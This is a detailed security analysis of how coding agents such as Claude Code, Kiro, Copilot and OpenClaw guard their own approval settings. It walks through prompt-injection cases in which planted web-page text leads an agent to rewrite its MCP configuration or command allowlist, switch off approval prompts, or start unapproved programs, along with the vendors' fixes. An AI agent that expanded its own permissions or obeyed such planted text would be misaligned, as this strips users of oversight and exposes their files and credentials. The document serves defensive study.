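If the requested path is a link, the Edit and Write tools refuse to write and direct the agent to the real file. The agent can then make a new request using the real path, which goes through the ordinary check. A folder earlier in the path can also be a link. If such a path starts in the workspace and ends outside it, Claude Code does not approve the write automatically in the mode that otherwise accepts edits. In auto mode, it asks the user instead of leaving the decision to the classifier, unless an existing rule allows the write. The prompt names the file that the write would reach.

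Anthropic describes two further safeguards. If Claude Code cannot work out where a path leads, its file tools refuse the operation, whereas Cursor had gone ahead with the unresolved path. When a tool opens a file after approval, it also confirms that the path still leads to the place the permission check approved. Otherwise, another program could change a link while the user was reading the prompt, and the agent would write to a file that nobody had approved.

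With these rules, the fourth step of the check can show an accurate name. They also match Wiz's advice that vendors resolve links before asking, warn clearly about files outside the workspace and write nothing until the user agrees.

### Changes made by commands

A coding agent can also change files by running terminal commands, and the harness may be unable to determine from a command's text which files it will change. Claude Code covers some simpler cases, such as when a command sends its output to a named file. It then applies the same rules as if the agent had edited that file directly. Since version 2.1.269, it has also checked files written by `tee`, a standard program that copies output into a file. But the rules for file edits do not apply when the agent runs a script that opens a file itself. For those cases, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, whose limits apply to every process.

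VS Code's default check for file writes covers only writes outside the workspace, so a command that writes to the project's own `.vscode` folder would not trigger it. The user might still see a prompt under the separate rules for terminal commands, unless those rules already allowed the command. The file-write check can also miss writes outside the workspace when the command is obscurely written.

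The user also cannot rely on the editor's list of changed files to find such a write afterwards. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that the list includes only changes from supported editing tools, and advises users to check version control for changes made by terminal commands and scripts. That works for files in the project, but version control would not normally show a changed settings file in the user's home folder.

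Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends that users who want the agent to ask before supported edits to sensitive files use approval for sensitive edits. It cautions that this is not "a guarantee against changes from commands and other tools" and that auto-approve modes can bypass the check.

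## Confirmation that applies only in some modes: AWS Kiro

A confirmation prompt for edits to protected files gives no protection in modes that skip it. Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in July 2025, had this problem for months. Kiro's documentation page *Autopilot* describes two modes. In Autopilot mode, the default, the agent changes files without stopping for approval. In Supervised mode, it pauses after each round of work on a request in which it edited files, and the user accepts or rejects the changes. AWS's first fix for a flaw that let the agent rewrite its own approval settings added a confirmation prompt only in Supervised mode. In early 2026, researchers found that the agent could still rewrite one of the affected types of file without approval.

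### Two writable files in the first release

Johann Rehberger, who had reported the Copilot flaw two weeks earlier, tested Kiro on 15 July 2025, the day it was released. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes two configuration files that the agent could write to without the user's approval.

The project's `.vscode/settings.json` could hold a setting named `kiroAgent.trustedCommands`, an allowlist of terminal commands that Kiro runs without approval. A single entry can cover every command. The file `.kiro/settings/mcp.json` lists Kiro's MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Kiro started a new server as soon as the agent saved this file.

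As with agent A2 in the KAIST study, the agent could get a command run by editing the MCP file, without changing an approval setting. In Kiro, this also took an attacker fewer steps than changing the allowlist, after which the agent still had to request a command for Kiro to check against the altered list. Kiro ran a new command in the MCP file without any further request from the agent, and with the user's rights. A user who kept the allowlist empty and approved every command by hand was just as exposed. Because writing a start-up command into the MCP file amounted to approving it, the file needs the same protection as an approval switch.

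As with Copilot, Rehberger recommended asking the developer before every write. He also advised AWS to move sensitive options, such as the command allowlist, from the workspace to the user's profile.

### The fix in version 0.1.42

AWS released Kiro 0.1.42 on 1 August 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin of 7 October, earlier versions did not require confirmation before these changes in either mode, and 0.1.42 required it only in Supervised mode. Autopilot, the default mode, still did not require it. Embrace The Red gave 0.1.42 as the fixed version without mentioning this limit, so readers could easily have thought that the update protected everyone. The bulletin lists 0.1.42 as both affected and fixed, which may be a mistake, although the version was still affected in Autopilot mode.

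The bulletin also states that an attacker needed local system access to inject instructions. Rehberger had described a remote attacker who only controls material that Kiro reads. The 2026 research supports his description, because its planted text came from a web page.

Autopilot users needed the prompt too, because Autopilot did not turn off every approval. Kiro still asked before it ran commands outside the allowlist, so these users had given up control over edits to code but kept control over commands. The agent could take away that remaining control by editing the allowlist. Letting an agent edit files freely can't sensibly include letting it expand its own permissions. There is a case for limiting the prompt to Supervised mode, since people use Autopilot to avoid interruptions and AWS presents Kiro as a way to work more efficiently with agents. But many users had never chosen Autopilot,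 because it was the default.

Approval settings therefore have to be protected in every mode. This is most important in the mode with the fewest prompts, where the agent does the most work without anyone watching. If protection depends on the mode, it also depends on who can change the mode, which Kiro stores under the key `kiroAgent.agentAutonomy`. Neither Rehberger nor the 2026 researchers report an attack that changed this value.

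Supervised mode was also a weak place to put the protection. Kiro's *Privacy and security* describes the mode as "a code review workflow, not a security control". The user reviews ordinary edits only after they have been written to disk, so rejecting one has the same limits as Copilot's "undo" button. AWS's bulletin does not specify whether the prompt in 0.1.42 came before the write or was part of this later review.

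### The 2026 finding by Intezer and Kodem

On 11 February 2026, researchers from the security companies Intezer and Kodem Security reported that Kiro's agent could still rewrite its MCP configuration without approval. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes successful tests on version 0.9.2 under macOS and version 0.10.16 under Ubuntu. The attack worked with Kiro's default settings.

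This time, the file was the copy of `mcp.json` in the user's home folder. The agent's file-writing tool could also write there, as in Stepankin's test of Copilot. Moving the allowlist to the user's profile, as Rehberger had suggested, would not have protected it from that tool unless AWS had also restricted where the tool could write.

In the demonstration, the user asked Kiro to fetch a web page containing planted text, and approved the fetch. Kiro then added a server to the configuration, reloaded the file and started the server. The user never approved changing the configuration or running the program. The program sent only the computer's name, the user's name and the operating system type to an address on the same machine, which was enough to prove that it had run.

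The attack succeeded within one or two attempts. However, the user's request in this demonstration told Kiro to act on the page's contents, so the attack may succeed less often when a user only asks for a summary.

The Hacker News attributes the finding to the limited 2025 fix, which still let Autopilot write the file without confirmation. Fishbein says the root cause was that `mcp.json` was not among the paths Kiro protected. Both explanations can be true, because Kiro's prompt for this file worked in one mode, and its separate protection for other files did not cover `mcp.json`. Fishbein does not report a test in Supervised mode, so it is unclear whether the 2025 prompt still worked there.

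The researchers sent their report through HackerOne, which passes vulnerability reports to companies, and it reached AWS's disclosure team on 6 March. On 3 April, AWS replied that the latest release of Kiro contained the fix, but it did not name the version. The researchers checked version 0.11.130, eight months after version 0.1.42, and confirmed that it was no longer vulnerable.

AWS decided not to issue a CVE, and the 2025 flaws had not received one either. On 21 July 2026, The Hacker News found no entry in the US National Vulnerability Database and no complete list of affected versions from AWS. Tools that search for vulnerable software by CVE number would therefore have missed this flaw. Intezer reported no real-world attacks. It tested only the editor, so its results do not show whether Kiro's command-line and web versions had the same weakness.

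AWS did issue a CVE for a closely related flaw. *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), its bulletin of 2 June, describes how Kiro's agent could write to files such as `.vscode/tasks.json`, whose commands could then run when the user opened the folder. AWS credits the security company Cymulate and lists 0.11 as the fixed version. Anyone who updated because of that bulletin probably also received the MCP fix, although Intezer and Kodem confirmed it in only one build of the 0.11 series.

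The bulletin does not mention `mcp.json`. Kiro's release notes for 0.11, *MCP Registry Governance, Model Governance, and Document Attachments*, cover administrators' control over MCP servers and models but not the new file protection. A user could not tell from these documents alone that 0.11 had blocked the method Intezer used.

### Why the pop-up gave no protection

During the attack, Kiro sometimes displayed a pop-up saying that the MCP configuration had changed and asking for approval. But Fishbein reports that Kiro reloaded the configuration whatever the user chose, and that the new server started even if the user ignored the pop-up. In one respect, this could be worse than showing no pop-up, because a user who clicked to refuse could reasonably believe they had stopped the change and not investigate further.

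Consent has to come before the change takes effect. A product can ask at either of two points:

- **Before the write.** The harness holds the agent's edit until the user answers. A refused change never reaches the disk, so no other program can read it. But this covers only the tools that go through the check.
- **Before the reload.** The product notices that the file has changed and keeps using the old configuration until the user accepts the new one. This also covers changes made by scripts or malware, but the altered file stays on the disk in the meantime.

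Kiro's pop-up appeared at the second point. It could have blocked the attack if Kiro had waited for the user's answer, as VS Code does when it asks whether to trust an MCP server before starting it. Asking at both points gives the best coverage, because a change that gets past the first question still has to pass the second.

### What Kiro does now

The repaired version asks the user before the agent writes to a protected file, in both Autopilot and Supervised modes. If the user declines, the agent skips the write and continues with the rest of the task. Kiro's *Privacy and security* (August 2026 edition) lists `mcp.json` among the protected files, along with everything in `.vscode` and `.git` folders, `.code-workspace` files and `.kiroignore`, which limits what the agent may read. Kiro matches `mcp.json` by its exact name in any folder, so the rule covers both the project's copy and the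 one in the home folder.

Kiro 1.0, which was available by July 2026, changed where approvals are kept. According to Kiro's *Capability-based permissions*, it replaced the old allowlist with rules that deny an action, ask about it or allow it. Kiro stores these rules in the user's home folder, even when they apply to a single project. Rehberger had recommended this move a year earlier.

Along with the move, AWS banned the agent from writing there. Kiro's *Permissions*, updated in November 2026, states that Kiro always refuses the agent's writes to the `.kiro/settings` folders in the project and the user's home folder, and to the folder that holds the rules for individual projects. So Kiro now refuses the agent's changes to MCP configuration in those settings folders, where it used to ask the user, and no setting can reverse this. Users can still change their approvals. If they choose "Always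 allow" in a prompt and apply it beyond the current session, Kiro saves the rule for them, so the agent doesn't need to write the file.

For some other files, including those in `.vscode` and `.git` folders, Kiro asks for confirmation even if the user has set an "allow" rule. The exception is AWS's managed cloud sandbox, an isolated machine on which Kiro runs some sessions. There, in a workspace the user has trusted, a broad rule in the user's own settings can turn off these prompts, but it cannot lift the ban on writing to the settings folders.

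The table compares each protection with the two requirements.

| Protection | Does it hold in every mode? | Does consent come before the change takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt added in 0.1.42 | No, only in Supervised mode | Unclear from AWS's bulletin |
| Pop-up seen in the 2026 tests | Unclear, since it appeared only in some cases | No, Kiro reloaded the file regardless |
| Prompt for protected files, documented in August 2026 | Yes, in Autopilot and Supervised mode | Yes, Kiro asks before writing |
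| Ban on writing to settings folders, documented in November 2026 | Yes, and no setting can lift it | The agent cannot make the change at all |

Intezer and Kodem confirmed independently that their attack no longer worked in 0.11.130. The evidence for the later ban is Kiro's own documentation.

AWS has since added a mode that further tests the first requirement. Kiro's *Changelog* records that version 1.4.154 renamed Autopilot "Accept file changes" and introduced "Approve for me". In the new mode, a language model approves actions it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user. It checks only actions that no rule already settles. The ban on writing to the settings folders is such a rule, so text that misleads the model should not get a settings change approved. If the model is unavailable, Kiro asks the user.

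Kiro also offers a set of rules that allows nearly every action without asking, intended for places such as a container that the user discards after the task. Even under these rules, the agent is banned from editing its own permissions.

Terminal commands remain harder to control because a command that the user has allowed may itself write files. The old allowlist checked only the beginning of a command, so an unapproved command could run if it followed an approved beginning. Kiro now splits compound commands and checks each part. In recent versions of the editor, it generally blocks Bash and PowerShell commands that it cannot analyse well enough and prompts the agent to rewrite them. Kiro, like Anthropic, recommends a sandbox to limit which files an allowed program can reach.

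## Settings changed through the agent's own configuration tool: OpenClaw

Kiro blocks writes to its settings folders by checking which file the agent wants to change. Some agents also have a tool for changing configuration. The agent gives the tool the name of a setting and a new value, and a separate service writes the file. A check on file edits then has no path to compare, so the product needs another check on the settings themselves. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had such a tool in early 2026, and its developers had to fix the tool's protection three times.

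### The gateway and its two write actions

OpenClaw describes its product as a personal assistant with a lasting memory that people can reach from any device. A user can send a task from a phone, have it run on a server and get the result back in chat. A service on that server, called the *gateway*, connects the chats, agents and tools. It keeps their settings in a file in the user's home folder.

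OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* describes two ways for programs to change those settings through the gateway. `config.patch` merges a partial change into the existing configuration, while `config.apply` replaces all of it. In spring 2026, the agent could use both through a built-in tool that only the owner's sessions were meant to have. The gateway applied many changes without restarting.

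The settings included those for approving terminal commands. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw runs commands without asking unless the user chooses stricter settings, so the first flaw mattered to people who had chosen to be asked. According to the same page, the machine that runs the commands stores a second approval policy, and prompts disappear only if both policies allow it. A user who had tightened both may therefore have kept the prompts after an agent changed the first policy.

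### Three fixes in about a month

The first advisory appeared on 3 April 2026. According to its title, the model could silently turn off approval of command execution through `config.patch`. The advisory gives little further detail. OSV's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026) reproduces it and also records that the maintainers accepted the report instead of closing it as outside their trust model, the project's statement of whom it trusts with what.

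The fix stopped the agent's tool from changing some settings. In source code dated 18 April, OpenClaw (2026) listed six, all concerned with running commands. They included whether to ask the user, how strictly to restrict commands and which programs counted as safe. Before passing on a change, the tool compared the resulting configuration with the current one. If any of the six values differed, it rejected the whole request.

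Comparing the two configurations is more reliable than searching the request for forbidden names, because it also catches an agent that changes the approval setting by replacing the whole configuration and leaving that setting out. By 18 April, the tool also refused to switch on any option that OpenClaw's security audit flags as dangerous. These checks applied only to the agent's tool, so the owner could still change the same settings by other means.

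On 25 April, a second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), reported that the guard had missed several other settings that only the operator (the person who runs the gateway) should control. These include the sandbox policy, MCP server configuration, the switches that enable plugins, the gateway's login and encryption settings, and limits on file and network access. Several of these can matter as much as the approval setting. An agent that loosens the sandbox policy gives its commands access to more of the machine, and plugins run inside the gateway's own process.

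The second fix added these settings to the list. It also covered changes to individual entries in lists of settings and values set for a single agent, which can override the general ones. The April code had compared only the general values, so it could have missed a change to one agent's own entry.

Version 2026.4.23, released three days later judging by OpenClaw's date-like version numbers, replaced the list of protected settings with a short list of settings that the agent may change. The third advisory, published on 5 May and reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), explains that the maintainers had updated the old list by hand and that it had fallen behind as the configuration grew. The settings the old list still missed included those for command execution, network traffic and credential forwarding. Roo Code's list of protected files had fallen behind in a similar way.

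| Advisory | Affected versions | First fixed version | Severity in the advisory | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2026 | Up to 2026.3.24 | 2026.3.28 | High, 8.2 | The agent's tool could no longer change command-approval settings |
| 25 April 2026 | Before 2026.4.20 | 2026.4.20 | Medium, 6.0 | A longer list of protected settings, including values for single agents |
| 5 May 2026 | Before 2026.4.23 | 2026.4.23 | High, 8.8 | A list of the only settings the agent may change |

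An owner who read the April advisory and installed exactly the version it recommended, 2026.4.20, was still exposed to the third flaw.

### Forbidden-key and permitted-key lists

Each setting in a configuration has a name, called a key, and a value. A *forbidden-key list* names the keys the agent may not change; it may change any others. A *permitted-key list* names the only keys the agent may change. Security writers often call these a denylist and an allowlist.

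In this invented example, an agent has six keys, of which four protect the user and two are for convenience. The forbidden-key list names the four protective keys, and the permitted-key list names the two convenience keys. The last row of the table shows a key that a later release adds.

| Key | What it decides | With the forbidden-key list | With the permitted-key list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ask_before_commands` | Whether the agent asks before it runs a command | Agent cannot change it | Agent cannot change it |
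| `sandbox` | Which files commands can reach | Agent cannot change it | Agent cannot change it |
| `mcp_servers` | Which helper programs start | Agent cannot change it | Agent cannot change it |
| `login` | Who can connect | Agent cannot change it | Agent cannot change it |
| `model` | Which language model answers | Agent can change it | Agent can change it |
| `reply_only_if_named` | Whether the agent stays silent in group chats until someone names it | Agent can change it | Agent can change it |
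| `ask_before_payments` (new) | Whether the agent asks before it spends money | Agent can change it | Agent cannot change it |

The two designs give identical results for the original six keys, so no test on that release could distinguish them. Then the developers let the agent make purchases and add `ask_before_payments`. Whoever writes the payment feature forgets to update the list, which is in another part of the code. With the forbidden-key list, an agent under prompt injection can switch off the payment prompt and spend the user's money. The same oversight does no harm with the permitted-key list, because the agent can't change unlisted keys.

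With a permitted-key list, the agent cannot change a new setting until a developer lists it, even if the setting is harmless, such as the language of replies. Users will notice this and complain, whereas a missing entry on a forbidden-key list goes unnoticed until someone looks for it or exploits it. *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an analysis of OpenClaw's third fix by the security company Miggo, gives the same reason for preferring the new design, which is that it protects new settings by default.

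Each entry in a permitted-key list still has to be chosen carefully. If an entry covers a whole branch of the configuration, any key later added to that branch also becomes writable, and the original problem returns. OpenClaw kept its list narrow. From version 2026.4.23, the agent could change only certain prompt and model settings, and whether it waits to be mentioned before replying. Even these settings carry some risk, because an agent that answers every message in a group chat reads more text from strangers, and a weaker model may be easier to mislead.

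### A bypass from model to operator

The maintainers described the second flaw as "a model-to-operator guard bypass, not a remote unauthenticated gateway compromise". It gave the model powers that belonged to the operator. An attacker did not need to connect to the gateway, but prompt injection had to succeed against a model with access to the configuration tool. In a remote unauthenticated compromise, anyone who could reach the gateway over the network could change its settings directly without logging in.

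This makes an attack harder and exposes fewer people. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* now advises owners to deny the gateway tool to any agent that handles untrusted content, and an agent without the tool could not have used these flaws. But restricting the tool to the owner gives less protection than it may seem to, because the agent can encounter planted instructions while carrying out the owner's own request, such as summarising a web page.

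The maintainers rated the second flaw medium and the third high, although exploiting either one required the same tool and a misled model. In the third advisory, they reasoned that OpenClaw's security model does not treat the AI model as trusted, and that this guard was the explicit boundary between the AI model and lasting changes to the configuration. That reasoning applies equally to the second flaw, but the third exposed additional settings, which may justify part of the difference in ratings.

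Severity scores don't settle the matter, because the scoring system has no obvious place for a model that acts on someone else's instructions. The advisory for the second flaw gives it 6.0, assuming an attacker who has no rights on the system and needs some participation by the user, which fits the person who planted the text. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026), the CVE entry for the same flaw, also gives it 6.0, but assumes an attacker who has some rights and needs no user participation, which fits the model that followed the text.

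The ranking of the first two flaws also depends on the version of the scoring system. The advisories use version 4, which puts the first well above the second. Under the older version 3.1, the first scores only 6.5 (medium) in GitLab's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026), while the second scores 7.1 (high) in GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026). An organisation that updates software in order of score could reasonably have fixed either flaw first.

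The "high" rating fits better for an owner who lets the agent read web pages and relies on approvals or a sandbox. Those controls are meant to limit the damage after the model has been misled, so the fact that an attacker must mislead it first is a weak reason to treat losing them as less severe. The changes could also survive a restart, so an agent could keep working under loosened settings long after the planted text was gone. The medium rating is reasonable for someone whose agent reads only their own notes. None of the three advisories mentions a real attack.

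### Why users want an agent that configures itself

People use OpenClaw from a phone while the gateway runs on another machine. If the agent can't change its own configuration, a user who wants to connect another chat service or add a plugin may have to log in to the server and edit a long file of unfamiliar settings. An agent that can change its configuration can find the right setting, explain it and make the change for the user.

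Add-ons written for this purpose show that there is some demand, though not how much. On ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw add-ons, *configure OpenClaw* tells the agent to explain a small change and write nothing until the user confirms. This procedure is sensible, but only the model enforces it, so prompt injection can defeat it. Another add-on, which ClawHub flagged as suspicious, sometimes applied changes without clear confirmation. For settings that the configuration tool protected, it told the agent to edit the configuration file directly. A strict guard on the tool can therefore lead users to have the file edited directly, where that guard doesn't apply. OpenClaw's documentation also warns that giving file tools access to a broad folder, such as the whole home folder, can expose the configuration to them.

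The forbidden-key list already inconvenienced users because the tool rejected any change to the six command settings, even one that tightened them. An owner could not, for example, ask the agent by chat to start requesting approval. The permitted-key list blocked many more changes, so users had to do most configuration by hand or through another program.

OpenClaw has since restored much of the convenience in a different way. By late October 2026, the agent's gateway tool could no longer write configuration. The agent instead sends a request to a separate setup agent, which is limited to a fixed set of operations, such as creating an agent, installing a plugin or changing one setting. In August, OpenClaw required a person to approve every such request in the operator's interface, and a "yes" in the chat did not count. The user could open that interface from the machine that ran the gateway,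 which did not help much if they had only a phone.

By late November, OpenClaw let users approve a change in the chat where the request began, by pressing a button or typing a command that names the request. An ordinary "yes" in the chat still does not count. The approval covers only the exact change that OpenClaw showed the user, and a request expires after ten minutes. This restores most of what phone users had lost and still leaves the decision to a person.

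That protection applies only to agents with restricted permissions. In Full Access, which can be the default, OpenClaw applies permitted changes without asking anyone. Kiro's first fix had a similar limit: its prompt did not appear in the default mode. The limit is easier to justify in OpenClaw, because an agent with Full Access can often already run commands without asking and so has less to gain from changing its settings. But the documentation warns that explicitly choosing Full Access can authorise changes that let the agent run code on the host, even if the owner has denied it the tools for doing so directly.

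Owners who want to be asked in every mode can set `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to false. Setting it to true gives the agent standing permission to make changes. To broaden that permission, either the operator must do so directly or a person must approve the exact change.

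## Approval settings that arrive with a project

In the Copilot, Kiro and OpenClaw flaws, the agent changed a setting on the user's machine. A downloaded project can also already contain the setting, as VS Code's workspace approval switch made possible in 2025. Checking the agent's edits doesn't help in that case, because the agent made none. The user's protection depends on how the agent combines the project's settings with the user's own, and on what it does with the project's settings before the user agrees to trust the project.

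### How Claude Code combines settings files

When several sources give the same key different values, Claude Code uses the value from the highest source in this order, according to Anthropic:

1. Managed settings.
2. Settings given on the command line for one session.
3. Local project settings, in `.claude/settings.local.json`, which hold one person's choices for one project.
4. Shared project settings, in `.claude/settings.json`.
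5. User settings.

The user's general settings have the lowest priority. This order works well for preferences. If a team has agreed on a language model for a project, new members get it automatically, and anyone who disagrees can override the choice in their local file. But for approvals, the same order would let whoever wrote the project decide what the agent may do on the user's machine without asking.

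Claude Code handles lists differently. It combines the permission rules from all the files, so a project can't delete a rule that the user has set. For example, a user's ban on reading password files still applies even if the project allows reading them. But a project can add an allow rule for an action that the user has no rule about, and Claude Code then stops prompting the user before that action.

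For a few keys, the strict value applies no matter which file sets it. One of them, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, stops the agent's file tools from reading outside the project. Anthropic lets a project turn this block on but not remove one the user has set.

Letting a project add approval prompts but not remove them fits approvals best, because a bad setting does far more harm by removing prompts than by adding them. A team that keeps deployment scripts in its project may reasonably want the agent to ask whoever is using it before it publishes code. If a malicious project adds prompts, the user loses some time and will probably notice, but if it removes them, the user may lose files or passwords, and a missing prompt is hard to notice. The drawback of never letting a project remove prompts is that each team member has to approve the same harmless test command. Anthropic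 compromises by accepting a project's allow rules only after the user has trusted the folder.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Claude Code stores the user's answer to its workspace trust dialog in their home folder, so a project can't supply the answer itself. The dialog works only if nothing risky in the project takes effect before the user answers, and Claude Code failed to meet that condition several times in 2025 and 2026.

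According to Anthropic's advisory of 3 October 2025, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a bug in the trust dialog meant that Claude Code could run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog. The user only had to start Claude Code in the project's folder. OpenCVE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) lists the severity as 8.7 out of 10 and the first fixed version as 1.0.111.

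The advisory doesn't name the settings involved, but Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), the two Check Point researchers who found the flaw, do in *Caught in the Hook*. They explain that Claude Code normally asked before starting the MCP servers that a project defined, but two keys in the project's settings file could approve them in advance. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approved every server, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approved only those it listed. In the researchers' test, a calculator standing in for an attacker's program opened on top of the trust dialog before anyone had answered it.

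Anthropic fixed this within three weeks by making the servers wait for the user's approval even when a project had set these keys. The fix changed when the keys took effect, but a project could still set them.

The same researchers found that a project could change the internet address Claude Code sent its requests to. Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the dialog, and its requests included the key to the user's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by holding back all requests until the user agrees. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two more ways a project could run code too early, one through Claude Code's project settings and one through Git's. Anthropic fixed both in version 2.0.71.

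GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code set its permission mode. Claude Code determined the mode from its settings files, including the project's, before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. If a project set `permissions.defaultMode` to `bypassPermissions`, the least restrictive auto-approve mode, the dialog did not appear when the user first opened the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53 and disclosed it on 19 March 2026, with a severity of 8.8. It classified the weakness as reliance on untrusted input in a security decision, a much more accurate label than "command injection" was for the Copilot flaw. The US cybersecurity agency's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), dated the next day, lists no known exploitation.

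That fix restored the dialog but apparently left the setting in force. Anthropic states that `bypassPermissions` took effect from any settings file before version 2.1.257. *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Morph, dates that version to 1 September 2026. A project could therefore still ask for this mode for more than five months after the advisory, although a user would normally have seen a separate warning first.

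A month after that advisory, Anthropic disclosed a flaw in how Claude Code recognised folders. Intruder reports that versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 decided whether the user had already trusted a repository by reading a file in its Git data, without checking that file. An attacker who knew or guessed the path of a trusted folder could make a malicious repository pass as that folder. Claude Code then skipped the dialog and ran the project's hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) gives the severity as 7.7, and version 2.1.84 contains the fix.

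### What four trust dialogs disclosed

Even a dialog that appears in time protects users only if they understand what they are agreeing to. *TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 7 May 2026, examines what happens after the user says yes. The researcher, Rony Utevsky, studied Claude Code 2.1.129 in detail, then ran the same test on three other command-line agents: Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

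All four started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. In these tests, the servers ran without a sandbox. They started before the model had done anything, so there was no tool call for an approval prompt to stop.

| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
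| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Each dialog preselected trust, so pressing Enter once was enough to grant it. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog included a warning that a project's MCP file could run code, and an option to trust the folder with its MCP servers turned off. The newer dialog contains the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a statement that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Adversa AI objects that this understates the permission, since an MCP server can also read login keys and other projects elsewhere on the machine.

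Adversa AI also identifies `permissions.allow` as a slower way to get a similar result. A project can use this setting to approve particular tools in advance, including those of its own MCP server. The model still has to call the tool, but when it does, the user sees no approval prompt.

The company published working demonstrations for all four agents, so others can check its main finding. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* covers the research and quotes the company but does not report a separate test.

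### Build servers, where nobody can answer

Many teams run agents on a build server, a machine that automatically tests each proposed change to a project. Anthropic publishes a GitHub component for this, which starts Claude Code from another program, so there is no terminal to display the trust dialog and nobody to answer it. Adversa AI found that Claude Code went ahead as if the user had agreed. The component also approved the project's MCP servers automatically, so a malicious change needed to include only the file that defines them.

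The danger is greater on a build server than on a developer's machine. On a public project, a stranger can propose a change, and the build server may test it before anyone has read it. Build servers also often hold the passwords and keys a team uses to release its software. When Adversa AI ran a test on its own project, its MCP server sent out every environment variable on the build server, including a dummy secret the company had planted.

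When nobody is there to answer an approval request, a product has to either allow or deny it. For the agent's own actions, Anthropic has since chosen to deny. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.302, unattended runs with no permission mode set start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program grants it. This limits what a misled model can do, but it would not by itself stop an MCP server that starts before the model's first call. Adversa AI advises teams to run Claude Code unattended only on changes that someone has already reviewed, and to keep important credentials off those machines.

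### Whether trusting a folder covers its settings

Anthropic declined the TrustFall report as outside its threat model, as it had with GhostApproval. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic holds that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, including its MCP servers. CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the user answered, whereas in TrustFall it ran afterwards, as intended. Adversa AI gives no response from Google, Cursor or GitHub. It had decided not to report a convention shared by four products to each vendor as a bug.

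Microsoft takes a similar position for VS Code. It says that once a user trusts a project, MCP servers defined in that project can start without another prompt, and it tells users to check the project's tasks, hooks and server commands before trusting it. This appears looser than what GitHub described in 2025, when users had to accept a separate dialog before VS Code started an MCP server.

A single decision is reasonable because new team members get a working set of tools without any setup, and people who meet a series of dialogs soon click through them all. Adversa AI accepts that vendors may draw the boundary there, but it objects, as Wiz does in the GhostApproval dispute, that the consent is not informed. Someone who trusts a folder may only intend to work on its code, perhaps after reading it, and not to let its programs start at once.

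Anthropic's own record supports this objection. In August 2025, after Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a project's hooks ran without further confirmation, Anthropic issued an advisory about the dialog's wording. In the advisory, which GitLab reproduces, Anthropic acknowledged that the warning did not properly explain that accepting it let Claude Code execute files without asking again. Anthropic thus treated the poor disclosure as a security defect. It made the warning clearer, but later replaced it with more general text.

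Adversa AI also points out that Claude Code treated two similar risks differently. Users saw a red warning with "No, exit" preselected when a project's settings specified bypass mode, but only the general question, with "Yes" preselected, when the settings approved the project's own MCP servers. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces, and that the red warning was an additional layer of defence on one of them. That explains the difference, but it doesn't give users any more information about the MCP servers.

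The vendors' position is reasonable for someone who has read a project's configuration and then trusts it. It is weaker for someone who presses Enter at a general question, and it hardly applies to a build server, where nobody gave consent. Gemini CLI already lists the servers, so better disclosure is feasible. But users can learn little from the names alone, because the project's author chooses them and can call a malicious server "linter", the usual word for a tool that checks code style. A dialog that also showed the command behind each name, with refusal preselected, would give users a better chance of avoiding a malicious server.

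### What project files can still set

Adversa AI recommended barring project files from setting the two MCP keys and `permissions.allow`. Anthropic had already barred several other keys and has since barred more. The table shows how Claude Code treats some of the main keys in a project's shared settings file, according to Anthropic.

| Key | What it controls | Effect from a project's shared file |
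|---|---|---|
| `permissions.defaultMode` | The mode in which sessions start | Cannot select auto or bypass mode, but can select the others |
| `autoMode` | What the auto-mode classifier blocks and allows | None |
| `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt` | Whether to skip the warning before bypass mode | None |
| `sandbox.filesystem.disabled` | Whether to lift the sandbox's limits on files | None |
| `permissions.allow` | Actions that need no approval | Applies once the user trusts the folder |
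| `permissions.additionalDirectories` | Further folders that the agent may use | Applies once the user trusts the folder |
| `permissions.ask` and `permissions.deny` | Actions that need approval, or that Claude Code blocks | Applies |
| `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Whether anyone can enter bypass mode | Can forbid the mode |

These rules mostly let a project tighten approvals but not loosen them, with exceptions in both directions. A project can start sessions in `acceptEdits` mode, in which the agent edits, moves and deletes project files without asking. But it can't turn on `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, even though that setting only makes Claude Code stricter, by refusing any action it would otherwise ask about. A project that imposed this setting could leave the user unable to approve ordinary work.

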